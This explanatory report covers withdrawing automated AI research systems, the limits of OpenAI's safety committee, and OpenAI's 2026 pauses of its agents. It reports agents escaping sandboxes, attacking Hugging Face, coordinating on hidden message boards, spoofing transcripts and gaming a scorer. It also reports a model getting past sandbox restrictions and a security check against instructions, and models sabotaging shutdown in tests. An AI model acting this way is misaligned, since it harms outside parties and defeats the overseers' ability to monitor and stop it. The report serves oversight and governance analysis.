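# Withdrawing automated AI research systems after deployment, and governing those released as open weights

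## What an automated AI research system is, and what withdrawing it means

An automated AI research system is an AI model given the tools, computing power and permissions to carry out AI research or engineering tasks with little human direction. AI developers use such systems to help build their next models. OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that, by its own measurements, it has reached that goal.

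Withdrawing a system means taking it out of use after deployment. A developer or a government might want to do this because the system behaves in unintended ways, or because it speeds up AI development beyond what people can check. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get all the way to self-improving AI safely, and that it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Keeping that promise requires that someone be able to stop those systems, and how far anyone can do so depends on what the system consists of and who holds each part.

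### A research agent at work

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude worked as a researcher. Claude's task was to train other models out of ten known faults, including deception, flattering users and violating privacy. Working on one fault at a time, it searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained the model, tested it on public benchmarks and started again. In one run, Claude made more than 150 attempts to reduce deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and closed 82% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Six experienced researchers proposed methods that closed 20% of the gap on average, but they could not test and revise their proposals as Claude could.

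Humans played a small part in the research described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper found that giving the AI agents human ideas as a starting direction did not improve their results. But people chose the faults, the benchmarks and the rules, and a second AI agent read every method before it ran.

The loop is simple enough to write on one page. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which concerns agents that build medical AI models, includes one written as instructions to the agent. The agent edits the training code or the data code, records the change, runs the experiment and extracts a single number from the log. If the log has no number, the run has crashed, and the agent reads the error message and tries to fix the problem. If the number has improved, the agent keeps the new code and the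 trained model. Otherwise it restores the old code and deletes the model it just trained.

### The parts and who controls them

An automated AI research system has five parts. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The system needs computing power for inference, which means running the trained model, and for the experiments it launches. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the software use a computing cluster, a code store or an outside service. Stored outputs are the code, logs, datasets, trained models and write-ups that the work has left on disk.

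Scaffolds vary a good deal. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own sandboxes (enclosed workspaces), a storage system and a shared forum for findings. Faraday, the agent in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), has instructions to plan and analyse but never to write code. It hands all coding to a second agent, which has its own command line, and must keep going without asking for clarification.

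*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes between a model, which only produces output, and the conventional program that acts on that output. When a model "sends an email", it emits a request, and the program that holds the email account carries it out. Someone can stop that program by revoking its key, closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. The model's weights are therefore only one of several places to intervene, and often not the quickest.

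Who can intervene depends on how the developer deploys the model. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. A hosted model's weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners, and users can reach the model only through those companies' servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify.

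| Part | Internal deployment | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer and its cloud partners | Everyone with a copy |
| Scaffold | Developer | Usually the customer | User |
| Computing power | Developer, on owned or rented machines | Developer or cloud partner for inference; usually the customer for experiments | User, or the firm that rents machines to the user |
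| Credentials | Developer | Developer or cloud partner for access to the model; customer for the rest | User |
| Stored outputs | Developer | Customer | User |

In a hosted arrangement, the provider controls access to the model and the user keeps the rest of the system. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes more than 220 experiments that a team ran with three agents, all Claude models accessed through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to models. Had Anthropic or Amazon cut the connection, the agents would have stopped at once, but the team would still have had its experimental records and the software that directed the agents, and could have tried connecting another company's model.

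It is hard to predict how much ability the team would lose in such a swap. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) notes that purpose-built research scaffolds, with their fixed experiment cycles and specialised roles, make it difficult to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. An authority that withdraws one model therefore cannot assume that doing so removes the research ability.

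### Degrees of withdrawal

The mildest form of withdrawal is throttling, in which the operator caps the number of requests or agents, or the hours of computing power. Research continues more slowly, with every part of the system still in place.

Revoking credentials removes the agent's ability to act but leaves the model running. The model can still request an experiment, but the cluster rejects the request. Jobs the agent already submitted may keep running until someone cancels them, and other copies with other keys keep working.

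A pause halts the agents, and the jobs too if the order covers them. The operator intends to resume and keeps what it needs to do so, including the weights and the scaffold. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training (containers are isolated software environments in which programs run), then restored it with heavy additional restrictions.

Ending access means that the supplier stops answering requests from one customer, one class of customers or all customers. Those customers keep their scaffolds and results, and the developer can keep using the model internally unless the decision also covers internal use.

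Retiring a model is meant to end all use of it permanently, including the developer's own, but the weights stay in storage. The developer could therefore reverse the decision and load them onto servers again.

Deleting a system destroys its weights, which the developer cannot undo without a surviving copy or a new training run. Deletion removes only the copies that whoever deletes them can access, and it does not affect the system's stored outputs or any other model the system helped to train.

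These measures act on different parts of the system, so a more drastic measure does not always stop more of the system's activity. Revoking one cluster key may end an agent's access to experiments within seconds, but deleting a weights file from storage does not stop a copy already loaded on another server or a training job the agent has already started.

### Why research systems leave more behind

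An automated AI research system produces knowledge and further models, and both can remain in use after a company withdraws the system. Withdrawing a chatbot mostly ends a service, because users keep old conversations and perhaps some code, but nobody gets new answers.

In a small example reported by Fortune (2026), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, let a coding agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened the training time. When Karpathy applied them to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. Anyone who has the list of changes can use them, and the larger model would still train faster if the agent were switched off.

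Anthropic reports a case closer to the one that worries people, in which an AI system works on a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual training for good behaviour. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and consisted of just over 2,000 training examples built from simple templates or public datasets. Deleting Sonnet 5 would not remove those examples or their effect on the weights of any model trained on them. Anthropic reported these figures about its own models, and does not claim to have used the method in the released version.

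A model can also acquire some of another model's abilities through distillation, which means training it on the other model's outputs. Anthropic forbade Claude to distil its own alignment (roughly, its trained good behaviour) into the models it was repairing. Where no such rule applies, some of a withdrawn model's abilities may survive in models trained on its outputs.

Withdrawal can still prevent new findings, although it leaves existing ones in circulation. The agents did well on deception largely because they could try, measure and try again more than 150 times, and withdrawal ends that process.

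### Why a kill switch does not settle the matter

A kill switch is a maintained technical and organisational ability to stop a running system quickly. The term does not cover who should use it, or when.

Perez illustrates the point with an escalator accident. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. They could see the danger and needed no expertise or permission to press the button. With a research agent, the people nearest the off switch may be unable to tell that anything is wrong, and they may lack the authority to halt an expensive training run on suspicion.

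Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, which is often not possible for agents that operate in novel situations. They add that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier condition, needs a clearly defined "safe state", and irreversible actions may leave none. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Gardhouse and colleagues think this requirement naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

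The objection about rollback holds only in part for research agents. Restoring old code is routine, and the loop in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* does it after every failed experiment. But no procedure can make people forget a result they have read, or make a published dataset private again. The objection about triggers seems stronger, because research consists of doing new things, and a list of forbidden events will miss some of them.

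An agent might also interfere with its shutdown mechanism. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were artificial. In a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour the benchmark covered. Neither figure measures the rate in real deployments. But because research agents constantly edit software, both figures are reasons not to put the shutdown mechanism in software that the agent can edit.

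### Four conditions for a successful withdrawal

The cases in the following sections differ too much for a single test of success, so this report compares them using four conditions. The conditions are a working tool and do not come from any statute or standard.

1. Someone has the authority to order the withdrawal. OpenAI writes that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, which leaves open which people, and who can overrule them.
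2. Evidence arrives in time. Karpathy's agent completed an experiment about every four minutes, so at that rate a weekly review would look back on some 2,450 of them. The evidence must also be sound: Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of its research agents, and warns that the same monitoring may not work on future models, whose written reasoning may reveal less.
3. The order reaches every running copy. Inside a company, one researcher may have several agents at work, each with agents of its own. With published weights, nobody has a complete list of the copies.
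4. The system stays off, and so do equivalents that others run. If a rival laboratory or another model takes over the work, the withdrawal has changed who does the research more than whether it happens.

Perez, who writes about the law of stopping machines in general, asks four related questions: what a stop can physically interrupt, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The last two bear on whether a warning arrives in time and whether anyone acts on it. His questions do not cover the condition about equivalents, although he too warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

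OpenAI has published a small measurement of how quickly that can happen. On 7 August 2026 it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, to research environments with higher security, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattack. The figures cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model acts, is scored and is adjusted towards higher scores. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for this work fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. Because those other classes already had a much larger share, their increase offset about 85% of the drop, and the total hardly changed. The restriction on Astra held, but most of the computing power it freed went to training other models, a pattern OpenAI calls consistent with substitution. The measurement covers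 one week at one company and tracks computing power rather than research results, so the replacement work may have been worth less.

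## The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's executives can order a halt to systems that the company cannot safeguard. Its Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors with formal power over safety decisions, can also do this within limits. The documents that define the committee's power mostly concern the public release of models, but an automated AI research system can do most of its work before it is released, or without being released at all.

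### From advisory panel to oversight committee

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to its board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the first members. The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards, then recommended a more independent structure. OpenAI adopted it that September, and Altman left the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

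Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee receives reports on how models behave after release. It oversees launches "along with the full board", and this oversight includes the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The wording left some doubt about whether the committee's four members could delay a release without the rest of the board.

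A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time. The company wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money, and first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have objected to the restructuring. After a year of review and negotiation, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose). The committee stayed in the Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this among the conditions on which the state agreed not to object.

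### What the agreements allow it to order

The fullest public account of the committee's powers is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI and the state concluded in late October. Under it, the committee can order "mitigation measures" for a model that already satisfies OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The most severe measure the memorandum names is "halting the release" of a model or system.

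The committee also oversees and reviews safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". A separate contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. When directors of the PBC decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

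In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. However, they change who can hold OpenAI to those powers. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing.

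### Whether the powers reach a research agent inside the company

The memorandum does not define "release". The word ordinarily means making a model available to people outside the company, so the express power to halt a release does not clearly cover an agent that only OpenAI's staff use.

| Possible order | Position under the California memorandum |
|---|---|
| Delay or halt a new release | Express power |
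| Tighten safeguards on an internal research agent | No express provision; probably a "mitigation measure" |
| Stop internal use of the agent | No express provision; the approval right might cover it |
| Stop a training run | No express provision; the approval right might cover it |
| Withdraw a model after its release | No express provision |
| Delete a model's weights | No express provision |

A lawyer for the committee could argue that halting a release is only the most severe example of a mitigation measure, and that the committee may require any milder measure at any stage of development. Closer monitoring of an internal agent would fit that reading better than shutting the agent down, which could set the company back more than a delayed product would. A lawyer for the company could reply that the whole clause concerns conditions for release, since it ends with a reference to thresholds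 that "would otherwise permit release".

The committee has a better argument under its approval right, which extends to safety and security in model development and so must include training runs. "Deployment" could also include use by staff, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, uses the phrase "internal deployment" for one stage of a model's life. But an approval right works best when management brings a decision to the committee, such as whether to start a large training run, and an agent that is already running can continue without any new decision. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the right, so outsiders cannot check how it applies to such agents.

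The committee receives monitoring reports on models that OpenAI has already released, but neither the 2024 announcement nor the memorandum provides for recalling a model. The phrase "halting the release" might stretch to cover a hosted model, because OpenAI has to keep serving it. That argument fails for open weights, whose release is over once people have downloaded them.

OpenAI's rules for its own management cover internal use more directly. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models in internal deployment and requires the company to stop further development at "critical" capability levels. The campaign describes the framework as a policy on severe risks, last updated in April 2025. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own safety leaders judges whether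 a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions, although an appendix lets the board reverse them. The board might be able to use this power over an internal research agent, but the power belongs to the board as a whole and comes from a policy that OpenAI can rewrite.

OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is more limited. Written to satisfy Californian and European law and published in May 2026, it covers models in external deployment and reaches internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. That might include an agent that disables its monitors, but apparently not an obedient agent that speeds up research faster than people can check it. The committee's role is also limited. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would approve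 a unified safety framework, but under this one staff present material updates to the committee "for oversight".

### What is known of its use

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he gave a partial answer under oath, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

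Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee acts. It also suggests that much of the committee's influence comes from asking questions while the company is waiting for an answer. But the dates, models and reasons involved are not public. Both formal interventions were requests, and management seems to have complied, so it is not yet known what would happen if the committee gave an order and management refused. The quoted testimony also did not describe a halt to internal use or to a training run.

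The pauses of 2026 add little to this record. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain's review of September 2026 attributes the August pauses in training and evaluation to the company and mentions no order from the committee. The campaign could not establish whether the committee had any role in the decisions before the attack, or whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. Directors may have pressed for the pauses in private. The public evidence shows that management can stop its own work, but includes no test of the committee's power to make it do so.

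Observers disagreed about that power from the start. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, including control over safety procedures. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two delayed models provides at least some evidence, which weakens Weissman's argument, but it leaves open the narrower objection that the committee has never visibly overruled management on something management badly wanted. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the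 words on paper". Calvin later co-signed the September 2026 review, which rates OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases but potentially noncompliant on giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources.

### What the committee depends on

The committee depends on management for most of its information. The memorandum lets the chair attend all meetings of the PBC's board and receive the information that board receives, but this is of little use when the board is also uninformed. On 27 June 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". In July the company took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. A committee that relied on those responders would probably have received the same reassurance or heard nothing.

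In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. His knowledge might help the committee ask better questions, and he is unusually concerned about automated research. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI research could be fully automated in anything from several months to several years. He thinks that within six months of that point, AI systems could make more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The committee therefore has at least one member who would take a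 warning about research agents seriously if it reached him.

Directors also need staff to read logs, question engineers and follow up on answers. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grant-making and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation.

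The memorandum provides a remedy for the lack of staff. The PBC must give the Foundation the personnel and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. If the committee lacks help, the Foundation's directors have either not asked for it or not insisted on it.

Those directors have divided duties. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, counts eleven Foundation directors, of whom only Kolter and Christiano do not also serve on the PBC's board. Christiano attends that board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remain on the committee, three of its five members help run the company they oversee. D'Angelo's firm is also a large OpenAI customer. Under the mission-only rule, these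 directors must put the mission first on safety questions, but they still know what a delay would cost.

Finally, the committee relies on OpenAI's staff, who work for the PBC, to carry out an order by cancelling training jobs or revoking keys. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room on its *Safety* news page, describing the product as a new way to "track and stop AI workloads". Such a tool could make an order quicker to carry out, if its operators accept that the committee may give one.

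If executives refused, the Foundation's board could remove the PBC's directors and appoint others, but in practice nine people would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves. The committee's two outside members cannot remove the directors alone, so a serious dispute might end with the attorney general asking a court to enforce the memorandum. Rob Bonta, who negotiated the memorandum for California, sued OpenAI in November 2026, though on different grounds. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight, and names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major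 AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### Other developers and the White House Accord

Anthropic divides the same work between a trust and an executive. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, can choose a majority of the directors. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for approving certain decisions to train or deploy models. That officer is closer to internal research than OpenAI's committee is, but belongs to the management whose work is being reviewed. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold.

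On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. OpenAI already had such a committee. The auditor could matter more, because it might give directors evidence that management had not selected. But the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas California can sue OpenAI over the memorandum.

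In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study or test AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that the organisations' assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Depending on what each evaluation needs, assessors can see some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will test, among other things, the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. The results would be relevant to a committee concerned about research agents.

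The terms still leave OpenAI considerable control. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of the publication rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

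## How OpenAI paused its own agents in 2026

OpenAI's management stopped its own AI agents at least four times in 2026, as far as the public record shows without an order from the safety committee. It withdrew a long-running research model from staff, shut down the models behind the break-in at Hugging Face, paused reinforcement learning in August, and suspended most work with its most capable models in September. Because the agents ran on OpenAI's own systems, the company could stop them once it decided to. It had more trouble noticing that something was wrong and judging when the agents could safely run again.

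### A research model with faults its tests had missed

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and gave staff limited, monitored access to it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the model then misbehaved in ways that the usual pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access to it.

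One failure happened while the model was doing AI research. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a better way to adjust the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But under the contest's instructions, entrants submit their work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instructions instead. To do so, it spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its sandbox, where earlier models had given up.

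OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the same contest. A finding by OpenAI's research model had reached a competitor's model through a public web page, and pausing OpenAI's model could not undo that. This finding was harmless, but a dangerous one could have spread the same way.

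In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around it, writing in its comments to the user that it was doing so. OpenAI concludes that each step in a long task can look acceptable while the steps together lead to a result nobody would have approved.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which its models had been bad at. It built a monitor that follows a whole session, whereas older controls checked one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user probably understands the task best, but also wants it finished, and so has a reason to dismiss the alert.

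To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model connected to other machines under its user's account, and tried to reach some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and it notes that a model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay. This is weak evidence for a restart, although OpenAI restored only limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the following several weeks.

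OpenAI did not publish the length of the pause or name the person who ordered it. It presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, in which a developer gives a model to a few users, watches what happens and widens access as it fixes problems. The reasoning is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. That seems right, and monitoring did reveal faults the tests had missed. But the method works only if someone is watching wherever the model runs and the first failures do little damage. Neither condition held in the security tests OpenAI was running on other models that summer.

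### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most a model could do, in sandboxes it had tried to isolate from the internet. In July, agents taking the test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions. Most of the activity came from a research model called Internal Model 1, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents and never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, also took part, without the protections in the customer version.

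The company had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents from separate runs left notes for one another, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. After the 27 June alert described earlier, responders let the evaluation continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down an internal service that supplied software packages. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling this July incident did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was.

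OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The responders had treated the problem as a weakness in one piece of software. They repaired it, which wiped the message board as a side effect, and let the same kind of agents return to the same tasks before anyone had worked out why the agents were attacking the service. Some of them ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the first message board, and they soon built another message board.

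The tasks gave the agents a reason to continue. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

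Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. In its technical report, OpenAI calculates that the agents went from one compromised server process to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the theft of its credentials, replaced at least some of them and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

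On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, where agents were still extending their access. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. It took this evidence from Hugging Face to connect the two investigations. By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July, almost eight weeks after staff first saw the message board.

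OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Before July, it had used such monitoring on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The estimate is plausible, since agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But it comes from a test on a known incident, and the next failure may look different. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour.

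### Reaching every copy

Once OpenAI understood the alert, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, all within the first hours of 20 July. The company blocked ExploitGym from running and temporarily cut off outbound network access for all work in the affected research environment. It also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet.

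Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July OpenAI halted training and inference for Internal Model 1 and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic and which OpenAI's first count had missed. Even a company that owned all the machines and had strong reason to hurry needed nine days to shut down the last version it knew of, though that checkpoint may have done nothing harmful in that time.

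OpenAI kept the weights but moved them to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them. This is closer to retiring a model than to deleting one, and OpenAI could reverse it. To resume, each piece of work must separately meet conditions that include a restricted environment, network limits, monitoring and review. OpenAI says lower-risk security evaluations did not automatically qualify.

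OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, apparently treating it differently because of the setting in which it runs. In an evaluation the company built after the incident, running a model with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Those safeguards would not protect anyone from a copy run without them, but nobody outside OpenAI's control is known to have had a copy.

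Stopping the agents did not undo their work. They had placed code on Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data into public datasets. They had also left files in OpenAI's own storage, and on 19 July agents running a different internal model used some of that material to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had switched off Internal Model 1 a week earlier but done nothing else, another model could still have found those files.

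### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited two independent AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that some 700 had joined the attack. They thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the ExploitGym scorer worked. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives these figures and also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Anyone who relies on transcripts to decide whether to stop an agent would need to know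 which are genuine.

The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation run, and the shutdown itself. The evidence on who noticed and who decided is therefore mostly OpenAI's own account, which is more believable because it is unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as showing that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI has not explained why the May sighting never reached the people who could have acted on it, and writes that it is still reviewing how it handles such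 incidents.

In July, METR had proposed a more systematic approach, in which AI companies would log incidents of this kind and investigate the most serious ones in depth to find out what drove the behaviour and how training had produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms on access. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislation could require this after sufficiently severe incidents if companies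 would not agree.

### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's capabilities for cyberattack. The post describes the pause in the past tense, so outsiders learned of it only when it was over or nearly over.

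Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. The earlier pause of the long-running model had affected how staff used a finished model, whereas this one interrupted the development of new models. It covered only the latest models intended for deployment, and customers could still use OpenAI's existing products.

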